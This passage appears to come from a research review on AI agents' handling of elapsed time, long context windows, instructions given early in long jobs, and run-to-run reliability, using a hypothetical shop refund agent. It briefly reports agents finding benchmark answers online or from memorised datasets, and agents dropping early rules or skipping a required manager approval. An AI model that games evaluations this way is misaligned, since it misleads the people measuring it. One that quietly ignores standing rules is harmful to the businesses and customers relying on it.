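These errors come mostly from missing information. The time a model needs depends on its chips, how many other customers are using them, and the speed of its tools, and none of this appears in its input. Some developers sell the same model at two speeds. A larger model can learn what is typical, as GPT-5's weaker but real correlation suggests, but its accuracy is limited in the same way as that of an agent guessing at a policy it has never seen.

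Garikaparthi concludes that the remedy has to go deeper than timestamps and supporting software. The experiments don't establish this, because they gave the models no timing information. A harness already has the start and end time of each call, so it could give the agent a log of how long similar jobs took, but the study didn't test this.

### A clock wired into the model

Some researchers have tried building the clock into the model. In *ChronoState*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) froze the weights of an open model with 3 billion parameters and trained an add-on about 0.3% of its size. The harness sends the number of elapsed seconds, τ, directly into the model's internal calculations instead of stating it in the text.

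At each layer, a model represents its input as lists of numbers. The add-on changes each list *h* to

h′ = h + α ⊙ (γ(τ) ⊙ h + β(τ)),

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The lists γ and β depend on the elapsed time, and α is a learned setting that controls how strongly the time affects each entry. With invented values, take a single entry h = 2 with α = 0.1. If one hour gives γ = 1 and β = 0, then h′ is 2.2. If one day gives γ = 3 and β = 2, then h′ is 2.8. The later layers receive a different number after a day than after an hour, and training can teach them to choose a different action.

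The test problems resemble small pieces of an agent's job. A stored result is valid for a stated time, a background job needs so many minutes, or a deadline leaves a certain margin. For a deadline *D* seconds after the starting point and work that needs *R* seconds, the correct answer is to wait if

D − τ ≥ R

and to report a missed deadline otherwise. Some problems combine several such rules in a fixed order of priority. The model picks one of four actions.

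| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model, no time given | 37.3% |
| Original model, elapsed time in the prompt | 37.4% |
| Trained with the separate clock | 93.1% |
| Same trained model, clock set to zero | 55.1% |
| Same trained model, clock reading taken from another problem | 33.2% |
| Trained with elapsed time in the prompt | 98.9% |
| Ordinary code | 100% |

The first two rows also show a model that was given the time but didn't use it. Adding the elapsed time to the prompt made no difference until the model was trained to use it. After training, plain text worked better than the special clock. The trained model scored only 50.7% on a rule about when a usage limit resets, which it had seen only in combination with other rules.

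Siavoshian and colleagues don't claim that their clock is better than a line of text stating the time, and they recommend ordinary code for simple expiry checks. They argue that a separate clock gives more control, because a harness can omit a timestamp, a long input can bury it, and a customer can contradict it by claiming that today is 1 October. When the researchers put a wrong time in the text, the model followed the separate clock in 90.7% of cases. But it also followed the clock when the clock was wrong, so the shop would still need to check the source of the time. On this evidence, the model needs training to use time but doesn't need a new kind of input.

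### Timed tasks in a simulated home

Most of these experiments used small or older models. *Words to World* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested some of the strongest models available in autumn 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In one part of the test, an agent runs a simulated smart home, where the temperature and the state of each device keep changing while it works. It may have to run a device for a set period, check the effect later, or cancel a scheduled action that has become unsafe. The page that shows the rooms also shows the current time, so the agents had a clock.

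Fifteen of the tasks had timing conditions. Opus 5, running in Claude Code, met every timing condition on 10 of these tasks, while Astra and Sol, running in OpenAI's harness Codex, each met every one on 8. With so few tasks, a difference of two means little. It is more useful to compare these results with the overall smart-home scores, which were between 92% and 95% for the same three combinations. An average over all the tasks hides most of the trouble with timing.

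The agents usually scheduled their actions. When Claude Code and Codex failed, it was typically because the device wasn't in the required state when the test checked it, or because the room hadn't reached the target temperature or other condition by the deadline. These agents knew the time and planned ahead, but misjudged how long the effect would take or never went back to check it. A learned world model might help, but so might something simpler, such as a record of how quickly the room warms up.

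The harness also mattered. Opus 5's score for the whole smart-home test ranged from 93.6% in Claude Code to 45.1% in a harness called Factory Droid. In some runs with another harness, Hermes, the agent never set up the required future actions.

Dai and colleagues also let agents decide how long to observe a patient's vital signs before making a diagnosis. In Codex, Sol chose to watch for 6.4 hours on average and put the right diagnosis first in 56.7% of cases. When it was forced to watch for nine hours, the figure was 53.3%. If the test had 30 patients, the most in any of the study's tasks, the difference is one patient. But the agent did no worse with about a third less observation. Opus 5 watched for much longer, 31 to 48 hours, and the longest observation did not give the best diagnoses.

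### Whether larger models handle time better

None of the experiments so far varied a model's size while keeping everything else the same. The closest is TicToc's comparison of Qwen3 models, in which some of the larger models gained noticeably from timestamps and the small ones did not. Two other studies address size directly but reach different conclusions.

*Empirical Characterization of Temporal Constraint Processing in LLMs* (Marín, 2025) tested models of 2.8 to 8 billion parameters on whether a deadline had passed. In one scenario, a team must respond to a chemical spill within 20 minutes, and the alert went out 25 minutes ago. Three models, including Phi-3-mini with only 3.8 billion parameters, answered everything correctly, while Jamba, with 7 billion, got everything wrong. Marín found no link between size and accuracy and argues that language models need separate machinery for checking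 time limits.

The evidence is too thin for that conclusion. The test has only eight scenarios, so each answer is worth 12.5 points. The main table lists six of the eight models. Marín reports that the two worst models answered yes to every scenario, but yes was correct for half of them, so those models should have scored 50%, not the 0% in the table. The largest model was also less than three times the size of the smallest, a narrow range when some current models have hundreds of billions of parameters.

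When Marín changed the prompts from a conversational style to a structured format with a strict yes or no, the three models with perfect scores fell to 75%, 62.5% and 37.5%. Stricter scoring of the replies may explain some of the drop. Further training on 200 examples raised four of five models by 12.5 to 37.5 points and lowered the fifth by 25. The gains are consistent with TicToc and *ChronoState*, where training on examples of time-dependent decisions helped small models a great deal. They are also some evidence against Marín's claim that the problem lies in the architecture.

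*VANTAGE-Bench* (Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence on size, though on a different skill. Bhat and colleagues, most of whom work at Nvidia, gave 17 models video from fixed cameras in places such as warehouses and roads. In one task, the model has to state when an event starts and ends. The score is the time shared by the model's answer and the correct answer, divided by the total time the two cover. If a forklift accident lasts from second 10 to second 20 and the model answers 14 to 24, the overlap is 6 seconds and the total is 14, so the score is 43%. The input contains all the necessary information, so a low score means that the model failed to use it.

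Across four model families, the largest model scored an average of 7.5 points higher on this task than the smallest, though in one of the families it scored lower.

| Family | Smallest | Four times larger | Sixteen times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (2, 8 and 32 billion parameters) | 35.2 | 44.3 | 46.8 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 (2, 8 and 32 billion) | 39.0 | 47.3 | 50.5 |
| Cosmos3 (4, 16 and 64 billion) | 39.5 | 48.0 | 51.9 |

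The fourth family, Qwen3.5, fell from 42.5 to 36.9 points between 9 and 27 billion parameters. In the other three, the first fourfold increase in size added 8 to 9 points and the second added only 2.5 to 4. Such quickly shrinking gains suggest that size alone is unlikely to solve the problem. But at least one model in each of these three families shares a common base, so their results may not be independent confirmations.

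GPT-5.6 Sol, whose size OpenAI hasn't published, had the highest score of the 17 models, 55.7. Bhat and colleagues note that their evidence doesn't establish a limit on what further scaling might achieve. They also found that models often described events correctly but placed them at the wrong time, much as the agents in the appointment test noted the date and then ignored it.

Training data seems to have mattered as much as model size. Bhat and colleagues compared three models built on the same base, with progressively more training on data about the physical world. Across the three, scores for following a moving object rose by 26.1 points, but scores for placing events in time rose by only 3.7. The researchers suspect that developers have plenty of images with marked objects but very little video with precise times. If they are right, more computation on the usual data will do little to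 improve this skill, and someone will have to pay people to label when events happen in video.

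## Whether models use what a long context window holds

The agents that read the clock and still recommended an early night before an appointment a month in the past had the right fact in their input but didn't act on it. Models can fail in the same way with any fact in a long input, so some of the text in a context window may not affect the answer. All the documents of the simulated bank in *τ-Knowledge* would fill only a fifth of a million-token window, yet the best models did far worse with all of them in the prompt than with only the necessary ones.

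Breunig (2026), in *The State of Context Engineering*, recalls that at the end of 2024, after context windows had grown from about 128,000 tokens to a million, many people thought they could put everything in the input and stop searching for documents. Meta's Llama 4 Scout later offered 10 million tokens, but it was hard to run and never caught on.

### Why longer inputs cost more

For each token it reads, a model computes three lists of numbers, the query, the key and the value. To process a new token, it compares the token's query with the key of every earlier token. Each comparison gives a score s_i, and the model turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

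w_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j).

It then multiplies each earlier token's value by its weight and adds up the results. When the refund agent writes its answer, the words "store credit" in the policy should get a large weight.

The formula shows how extra text can draw weight away from the token that matters. If the decisive token scores 5 and all the others score 0, it gets 13% of the weight among 1,000 other tokens but 0.015% among a million. A model that had learned to score the decisive token at 11.9 would give it 13% even among a million. This is a simplification, because real models make many such comparisons in parallel in every layer. But it suggests that a model can learn to use a long input, and that the learning gets harder as the input grows.

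The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. Reading *n* tokens takes about n²/2 comparisons, which is 50 million for 10,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million. In *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025) say that developers commonly pretrain on short sequences, such as 4,000 tokens, because of this growth, and that this leaves models poor at handling longer ones. Their account fits Amodei's explanation of why models get worse on very long inputs.

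The KV cache consists of the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Llama-2-7B, a Meta model from 2023, has 32 layers. In each layer it stores a key and a value of 4,096 numbers per token, at 2 bytes a number:

32 × 2 × 4,096 × 2 = 524,288 bytes,

or about half a megabyte per token. An input of 128,000 tokens would need nearly 70 gigabytes, about five times as much as the model's own weights. A million tokens would need over 500 gigabytes for one conversation.

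Developers have several ways to reduce the memory and computation that a long window requires. The parallel comparisons within a layer can share keys and values. Llama-2-70B shares each set among eight, so it stores only about a third of a megabyte per token despite having ten times as many weights as Llama-2-7B. Google's Gemma 2 lets every second layer compare only nearby tokens. DeepSeek-V3.2 picks out a limited number of earlier tokens for each new one. Kimi Linear and Qwen3-Next replace most of their attention layers with layers that keep a running summary, whose size stays fixed as the input grows. The last three methods ignore or condense part of the input, so a model that uses them to handle a long window cannot necessarily make full use of its contents.

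### Finding one fact, and telling eight apart

The early failure to use information in the middle of a long context got its name from *Lost in the Middle* (2023). Liu, Lin and colleagues placed a document containing the answer among other documents and varied its position. Models did best when it came first or last. With the answer in the middle of 20 documents, GPT-3.5 did worse than with no documents.

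In 2024, Hsieh, Sun and colleagues published RULER, a set of 13 synthetic tasks that go beyond finding one planted sentence. Montgomery and colleagues ran it on versions of Llama-2-13B that they or others had trained further to extend the context window. The version with a 128,000-token window scored 81.9% on inputs of 4,000 tokens and 16.3% on inputs that filled the window. The models also did better on inputs well short of their limits. On inputs of 8,000 tokens, a version with an 8,000-token window scored 62.5%, and one with a 32,000-token window scored 72.7%.

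Chroma, a company that makes a search database, popularised the term "context rot" with a 2025 report by Hong, Troynikov and Huber. They lengthened the input for simple tasks without making the tasks harder. All 18 models they tested became less reliable as the input grew, and the decline was steeper when the question had little in common with the fact that answered it. Chroma benefits when developers believe that long inputs work badly, but groups with no search product to sell have since found similar declines on harder tasks.

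Leading models have mostly overcome the original failure. *SCOUT* (2026) describes them as near-perfect at the standard test of finding one planted sentence. *ATLAS* (unrelated to the memory design of the same name) is a 2026 test of 26 models by researchers at Meituan and Fudan University. It left out RULER's tasks on combining facts because the best models had become too good at them.

The retrieval task in *ATLAS* is harder, because the input contains eight similar items and the model has to return the right one. A shop assistant has a similar problem with a customer who has bought eight coffee machines for eight offices. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 85.0 on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and 49.7 on inputs of up to a million. The averages are weighted so that lengths from 512,000 to a million tokens count for about half of the second one. Together, the two scores imply an average of about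 45 beyond 128,000 tokens.

Models with windows of similar size differ widely on this task. According to Anthropic's figures in AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context*, Claude Opus 4.6 got 78.3% right at a million tokens, GPT-5.4 got 36.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 25.9%. Anthropic chose the comparison, though *ATLAS* also ranks Opus 4.6 first once inputs reach a million tokens. longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* reports that Opus 4.7 was worse than its predecessor at this kind of retrieval, but better at programming and following instructions.

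The overall *ATLAS* scores, which combine eight abilities, show how much the spread between models widens with length.

| Model | Inputs up to 128,000 tokens | Inputs up to 1 million tokens | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.1 | 70.5 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8 | 68.5 | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.7 | 58.2 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.9 | 51.8 | 26% |
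| GLM-4.7 | 39.9 | 15.8 | 60.5% |

Some of these losses come from missing text rather than from attention. When an input was longer than a model's window, the researchers cut out the middle. Opus 4.5, which has a 200,000-token window, scored 12 points lower at 256,000 tokens than at 128,000, probably in large part because it never received some of the text. A longer window would directly help such models.

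A larger model helps too, though it doesn't stop the decline. Qwen3-235B has about eight times as many parameters as Qwen3-30B, and it scored 46.6 against 33.4 on the shorter inputs. Extending the range to a million tokens lowered the large model's score by 25% and the small one's by 27%.

Reasoning before answering also raised scores without making models more resistant to length. *ATLAS* reports that reasoning models lose less with length than other models, but in two of the three models it tested both with and without reasoning, the reasoning version lost a larger share of its score. All three scored higher with reasoning at both length ranges.

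The loss also depends on the task. Scores fell most on retrieval and question answering, where several models lost more than 40% of their score, and least on understanding code. When the input was a long list of labelled examples and the task was to label one more, Gemini 3.1 Pro still averaged 98.3 over the full range. This gives some support to Amodei's view that models can learn a job from their context window, though labelling an item is much simpler than learning how Patel likes his videos cut.

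### Combining many facts

Answering many questions requires facts from all over the input. A shop manager might ask how many customers have had two goodwill exceptions in a year, and missing one record can make the count wrong.

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 11 models on questions about documents. Their scores fell by 23.9 points on average as the input grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens, and accuracy fell fastest on questions that combine several documents. Qwen3-Next, one of the models whose attention uses less computation, lost the least, at 11.2 points. Reducing attention's computation therefore doesn't have to make a model worse at long inputs, though the study suggests that another part of Qwen3-Next's design explains its smaller drop.

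How well models use a long context depends on the difficulty of the task as well as the length of the input. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.6 and others on inputs of 128,000 to 365,000 tokens. The strongest models did quite well on several of the basic tasks, but every model's score fell sharply as the tasks became harder.

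*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested models on yes-or-no questions that required increasing numbers of logical steps. Guessing would score 50%. Most models' accuracy declined sharply after 10 steps. Opus 4.7 kept up with GPT-5.5 until step 12 and was close to guessing by step 22, while GPT-5.5 stayed accurate up to step 16. All the inputs were well within the models' context windows, but they grew longer as the chains of reasoning did, so the result can't show which caused the failures.

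A high score on such a test can mislead if the model has already memorised the data. *LCM* (2026) describes a task where Opus 4.6 had to count the questions of a certain type in an input of about 131,000 tokens. The model recognised the public dataset they came from, matched all 3,182 questions to labels it already had, and gave the exact count of 521. The researchers threw out such answers. A model wouldn't have memorised a company's own records, so scores on public data may overstate how well it would handle those records.

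Models are still improving at these tasks. In one that requires following links through a large network described in a million tokens of text, Claude Fable 5 scored 79.4 and Opus 4.8 scored 68.1, according to Anthropic's figures as copied by jc-aiwiki. The shop may not want to wait for further improvement, because an agent can count customers with two exceptions by writing one line of database code. It gets the exact answer without reading the records. The model's difficulty with combining facts therefore matters less when the facts are in a database, but this approach doesn't help with a thousand emails.

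### A formula for size and context

Montgomery and colleagues tried to put training and context into one equation. They model the score on a task as

P = [1 − exp(−A (C/C₀)^α)] × [1 − exp(−B (n/n₀)^β)] × σ(n − L),

where C is the computation spent on training, n is the length of the prompt and L is the size of the window. A, C₀, α, B, n₀ and β are constants fitted separately for each task. The first bracket rises with training and levels off, and the second does the same with context. The last factor is the penalty. σ has to be a curve that stays near 1 while the prompt fits and drops towards 0 once it doesn't.

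The formula was fitted to 12 versions of Llama-2 with 7 or 13 billion parameters and context windows from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The tasks were arithmetic, common-sense questions and translation into English, with up to 511 solved examples in the context. The average error was 1 point for arithmetic, 3.7 for common sense and 0.7 for translation.

Since the second and third factors can't exceed 1, the first bracket is a ceiling that no prompt can raise. The published constants give roughly these ceilings, out of 100:

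| Model | Arithmetic | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 13 | 53 | 14 |
| Llama-2-13B | 16 | 63 | 16 |
| Llama-2-70B (not used in the fit) | 23 | 86 | 22 |

In arithmetic, the 13-billion model needs to reach only about 85% of its ceiling to match the smaller model at its best. A developer can therefore trade model size against context, but only within limits. Because the factors multiply, raising either by 10% raises the score by 10%. If a few examples have already brought the second bracket close to 1, as happens quickly in translation, more context adds expense with little benefit, and only more training helps. If the prompt is short and the task needs many examples, adding context is probably cheaper.

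The formula fits the refund case only loosely. The context in these experiments was always relevant, since each added example showed how to solve the task, so the formula predicts that a longer prompt never hurts until it overflows the window. Tests with irrelevant text show that a longer prompt can hurt sooner. The formula also gives an empty prompt a score of zero, whereas a real model can guess the shop's policy and may be right 70% of the time.

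The evidence for the formula is also narrow. The models used to fit it date from 2023, and their training computation differs by only a factor of two. Its predictions for Llama-2-70B were within about 3 points, but it underestimated Gemma-2-2B's common-sense score by 26 points. Qiu considers it a restricted law, since context infrastructure provides many things besides a longer prompt.

### Rules from the start of a long job

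An agent has to remember instructions without being asked about them, unlike facts. At message 300, for instance, it must still recall that message 2 ruled something out. In the VentureBeat news article *Long-running AI agents quietly drop compliance rules*, Anand (2026), a consultant, imagines an agent that checks a company's records for days and at some point stops applying its original rules. He blames diluted attention and argues that a million-token window only delays the failure, but he cites no study and gives no data.

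Two failures fit his story. In one, the rule leaves the window because the window is full or compaction drops it. A larger window helps by postponing this. In the other, the rule is still in the window but the model stops following it, and a larger window might make this worse by leaving room for more text.

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested the second failure with a scripted debugging job. At the second turn, the agent read a file with eight rules. Three required it to include something in every reply, such as an incident number, and five required it to leave something out, such as bullet points. Between 5 and 25 turns in, the user asked for a long report, and Gamage used simple text matching to check whether the agent followed the rules. In the main condition, the agent's input also included descriptions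 of 20 extra tools, which added about 10,000 tokens.

Mistral Large 3 included the incident number every time. It followed the ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5 and in 33% at turn 16. Two other models with detailed results, Nemotron Super 120B and Qwen 3.5 397B, showed the same pattern. The longest inputs were only about 35,000 tokens. By Gamage's rough estimates, Mistral Large 3 followed the ban less than half the time after about 11 turns, and Qwen 3.5 after about 7.

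A shop could easily miss this kind of failure. Suppose its agent must quote the order number in each reply and must never offer cash after day 14. If managers check only for order numbers, because they are easy to search for, the agent may appear to follow both rules long after it has started paying out cash.

Gamage tested only formatting rules, and says it is still unknown whether more serious rules fade at the same rate. A request for a long report encourages the agent to use bullet points, and any it has already used remain in the conversation as a pattern to copy. The earlier paper *Governance Decay* gives some reason for optimism about more serious rules, since it found that no model broke an organisation's policy while the policy was in its context.

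Length alone doesn't explain the result either. When Gamage tested two other models with neutral descriptions of similar length in place of the ones about cloud software, most or all of the effect disappeared. It seems to matter whether the added text resembles the work at hand. Larger size didn't protect the models. Gemma 4 31B, the smallest of the four with detailed results, almost never broke the rules. Gamage doesn't know why. Something in its training is a plausible reason, and if so, other developers could copy that training.

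Researchers have reported the same weakness in other settings. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) examines rules about format, style and persona in long conversations and concludes that models have difficulty applying a rule even when they have access to it. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) lists forgetting earlier instructions as a type of failure in agents that browse the web, operate computers, control robots or query databases. A web shopping agent, for example, might forget that the user wanted only new items.

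*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) studies agents that return to a task after unrelated work. A shop might tell its agent in the morning to get a manager's approval for refunds above a certain sum, then spend hours with it on stock levels. When a large refund comes up, the agent may handle everything correctly except the approval, which it skips. The proposed remedy is to extract such rules as they come up, store them separately and put the relevant ones back into the input when the task resumes. Gamage also found that repeating the rules in time gets agents to follow them again. This approach takes few extra resources and works with existing models.

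When breaking a rule would do serious damage, the harness can enforce it. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes a robot arm that must avoid an obstacle. By the time the arm gets close, the input holds tens of thousands of tokens and the warning is near the beginning. The researchers found that a stronger model didn't remove this risk. Their harness stores the obstacle's position outside the conversation and checks each route before the arm moves. Anand, like Gu, recommends much the same for business rules, and the research supports him on this point.

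### What a longer window cannot add

A future model that used every token in its window perfectly would avoid what Qiu calls utilization failures and many selection failures, because the shop could put a customer's whole file in the prompt. But the file still wouldn't include an exception that nobody had recorded.

Records can also be wrong. Breunig retells how Gemini 2.5 Pro played an early version of Pokémon in which a thirsty guard lets the player pass in exchange for lemonade. In the 2004 remake, the guard wants tea. The model mistakenly treated the tea as necessary and spent many hours looking for it, though it doesn't exist in the version it was playing. Breunig calls this context poisoning, because a false statement in the input keeps influencing what the model does. A longer window would have kept the mistake in the input for longer.

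Developers with access to the longest windows are still building tools to supplement them. OpenAI announced that in Codex, its coding harness, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes across context windows and search earlier windows for requirements and test results. Searching should recover many details that a summary would lose. But if the user changed a requirement partway through the job, a search could return both versions, and the outdated one could mislead the model, as happened in the experiment by Poikarayil and colleagues.

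An exact date on each record would settle many such cases, but not the dispute over when the coffee machine arrived. A perfect reader would notice that the courier and the customer disagree, but someone would have to ask the courier for proof of delivery to find out who is right.

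## Whether reliability rises with capability

Suppose the refund agent has the new policy, the customer's record and today's date in its input, and the shop tests it on the coffee machine case five times. The agent offers store credit four times and cash once. At that rate, the shop would be paying one such customer in five under the wrong rule without knowing which one, even though an 80% success rate would look respectable on a leaderboard. Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably an agent performs, as distinct from its average success rate. Defenders of scale expect reliability to improve as models do. A group at Princeton University has measured it and thinks it is improving much more slowly than success rates.

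### What an average hides

If every run succeeds independently with probability 0.8, the same agent can look almost perfect or rather poor, depending on the measure.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success in five runs | 1 − 0.2⁵ | 99.97% |
| Five successes in five runs | 0.8⁵ | 33% |
| Outcome consistency | (2 × 0.8 − 1)² | 0.36 |

Researchers write the first measure as pass@5 and the second as pass^5. A programmer who can run an agent five times and test each result may care only about pass@5. A shop that uses an agent to pay customers can't repeat a payment five times and keep the best attempt, so it needs a high pass^5.

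*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends sorting test results by scenario, task and repeated run. For the shop, the scenario might be returns after day 14 and the task this customer's coffee machine, while the repeated runs would be the five attempts. Without this sorting, an 80% average could mean either that the agent fails with the same few customers every time or that it occasionally fails with any customer.

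*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines outcome consistency as the average over all tasks of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent succeeded every time or never, 0.36 if one run differed from the rest, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two.

An agent that always fails therefore scores as perfectly consistent. The Princeton group designed it this way to keep consistency separate from success. This makes some sense, since a shop whose agent pays cash on day 21 every time will find the fault in its first test. But the score means little without the success rate.

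Scores from the group's early preprint are best ignored, because its formula gave zero to every task whose runs didn't all agree. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website that accompanies the study, explains the mistake and gives corrected figures. The corrected formula also has a small bias, because five runs often agree by luck. An agent with a true success rate of 80% on every task would average about 0.49 over five runs instead of 0.36.

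### Fifteen models, five runs each

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks, GAIA and *τ-bench*. The models were released over about 24 months up to the middle of 2026. GAIA has 165 questions that are simple for people but require an agent to browse the web, read files and combine several steps. From *τ-bench*, they used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an audit had found errors in the other 24. GPT-4o's airline scores from 2024 were based on all 50 tasks, so they are less trustworthy than they looked.

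The group divided reliability into four dimensions:

- Consistency is whether an agent reaches the same outcome, by similar steps and at a similar cost, when nothing about the task changes.
- Robustness is the success rate under altered conditions divided by the normal one. The researchers made tools fail 20% of the time, renamed fields and changed date formats, and reworded each request five ways.
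- Predictability is whether an agent can tell how likely it is to have succeeded. After each task, the agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100.
- Safety is how often an agent breaks a rule, such as refunding more than a customer paid, and how much harm results. A language model judges this.

The overall score averages the first three. The group reports safety separately, because an average can hide a rare disaster.

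Success rates rose steadily over the 24 months, while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on *τ-bench* but barely on GAIA, where Princeton found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that *τ-bench*'s fixed set of tools leaves less room for variation than the open web. They also had to block several ways agents could find GAIA's answers, including online copies of the questions and answers.

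Some dimensions of reliability improved and others did not. Newer models broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Their stated confidence also became better calibrated, especially for Claude models. But on GAIA, their confidence scores got no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and some recent models did worse. If the refund agent reported 80% confidence in every case and was right 80% of the time, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't help the shop decide which cases to check.

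Most models handled broken tools and renamed fields well, but many had more trouble with reworded requests, particularly on GAIA. A customer who writes "can I send this back" could get a different answer from one who writes "I'd like a refund".

The tracker lists the 15 agents without making the comparison with accuracy explicit, but its figures show a pattern when grouped by success rate.

| Success rate | Agents | Outcome consistency | Overall reliability |
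|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 1 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 28% | 2 | 0.69–0.70 | 0.72–0.76 |
| 44–71% | 8 | 0.55–0.73 | 0.73–0.84 |
| 75–80% | 4 | 0.81–0.87 | 0.84–0.87 |

Overall reliability rises with capability here, and the four most accurate agents are also the four most reliable. The Princeton group argues that reliability rises more slowly than accuracy, which varies by 63 points across the table while reliability varies by only 18. That comparison depends on how the group built its scales, and nobody can say how many points of reliability a point of accuracy should bring.

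Accuracy also gets into the reliability score directly. The predictability measure is

1 − average of (c − y)²,

where c is the agent's confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that always claims complete certainty gets exactly its own success rate as its score. Some of the rise in the last column is therefore accuracy counted again under another name.

### Whether larger models are less consistent

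Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with model size, but smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that a larger model has more ways to attempt a task and so varies more from run to run. If so, buying a larger model might not fix the shop's fifth refund.

There are at least two more mundane explanations. A weak model can be consistent because it keeps failing, like the agent with a 17% success rate. The settings may also matter. The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of tokens, to zero wherever they could. Reasoning models don't allow this, so they ran at their makers' default settings, which probably made them look less consistent than small, older models that ran at zero.

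The table suggests that consistency falls and then rises as models improve. A model that can't do a task fails every time, a better one succeeds now and then, and a still better one succeeds nearly always. Within single models the pattern was less clear, because consistency usually rose or fell steadily across GAIA's three levels of difficulty instead of dipping in the middle.

Newer experiments fit this account fairly well. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), agents looked for the root cause of software failures, and each agent ran three times. Moving from a weaker model, Luna, to a stronger one, Sol, mainly made the agents more dependable. The share of cases solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 points, while the share solved in some runs but not others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%. Scores for OpenAI's harness Codex ranged from 62% to 76% across runs on Luna, and from 86.7% to 87.8%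 on Sol.

Other results are less favourable to scale. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tests coding agents on engineering tasks in codebases they haven't seen. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit in 26.6% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 23.4%. Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 tasks at least once, against 36 for Astra, but Astra solved 15 tasks in all five runs, against 9 for Opus 5.5. A team that can test several attempts would prefer Opus 5.5, while one that needs the first attempt to be right would prefer Astra. Claude Fable 5.1's results varied the most within each task, but its overall score hardly changed between rounds of testing because the variations cancelled out.

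*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found the same cancelling when it repeated 50 tasks under identical conditions. The share of tasks whose score changed ranged from 18% for OpenAI's Sol to 46% for Anthropic's Sonnet. Across all tasks, the average change was 0.03 or less for every model, so a leaderboard would show nothing unusual.

Small differences in reliability are also hard to establish. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the larger model GLM-5.3 failed to return a valid result in 12 of 156 runs, and the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash failed in 6. A gap that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.22). A business that tested an agent 20 times and saw no errors would know even less about its reliability.

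### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton respond to the objection that reliability need not be measured separately because sufficiently capable models will also be reliable. They accept this for a model that is always right, since it is consistent by definition and can safely claim certainty. But they argue that current models are nowhere near that point, and that designers will keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Until models are always right, two models with the same accuracy can fail in quite different ways.

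Two agents at the refund desk can have the same 80% success rate but differ in consistency. Agent A mishandles every customer who has already used their goodwill exception, a fifth of the cases, and gets everyone else right. Agent B gets each kind of customer right 80% of the time. A scores 1 on outcome consistency and B scores 0.36. The shop can send A's bad cases to a member of staff and leave the rest to A, but someone has to check all of B's cases.

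So far the reply is convincing. It understates how early capability starts to force consistency upward, though. Because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, an agent with an average success rate of *a* must have an outcome consistency of at least

(2a − 1)².

That floor rises from 0.36 at 80% success to 0.64 at 90%, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time could not be as inconsistent as Agent B. The objection is therefore partly right, because consistency becomes less of a separate concern well before success reaches 100%.

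A high success rate doesn't guarantee robustness, because an agent can do well under test conditions and poorly under others. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared the same tasks with and without hazards in the agent's environment, over 202,290 runs. Hazards cut the success rate of the five best models from 92.9% to 46.3%. The five weakest lost 24.5 points, roughly half as much, though they also started from a lower rate. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93% of the tasks without hazards in a single attempt, but only 44% of the tasks with them, even when the best of four attempts counted.

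Every model that was run four times lost more tasks outright than it lost to inconsistency, so these agents had mostly stopped being able to do the work at all. The strongest models also became less consistent. Sol's gap between tasks it sometimes solved and tasks it always solved widened from 9 points to 27. One would expect this when a hard environment lowers a capable model's success rate to the middle of the range, where consistency is lowest.

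In *New Paper*, a post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say they think agents need between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable errors stop mattering in high-stakes autonomous work. For a shop with a thousand refunds a day, 99% accuracy means ten mistakes a day, 99.9% means one, and 99.999% means one every hundred days. The shop might well tolerate ten small mistakes a day, but a hospital or a bank probably couldn't.

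They also doubt that agents are on course for those levels, because they expect each tenfold cut in errors to be about as hard as the one before. Going from 99% to 99.9% would then take as much effort as going from 90% to 99%. They present this as an expectation, not a finding. If it is right, agents could improve steadily on benchmarks and a shop would still have to wait a long time before it could remove the staff from the refund desk.

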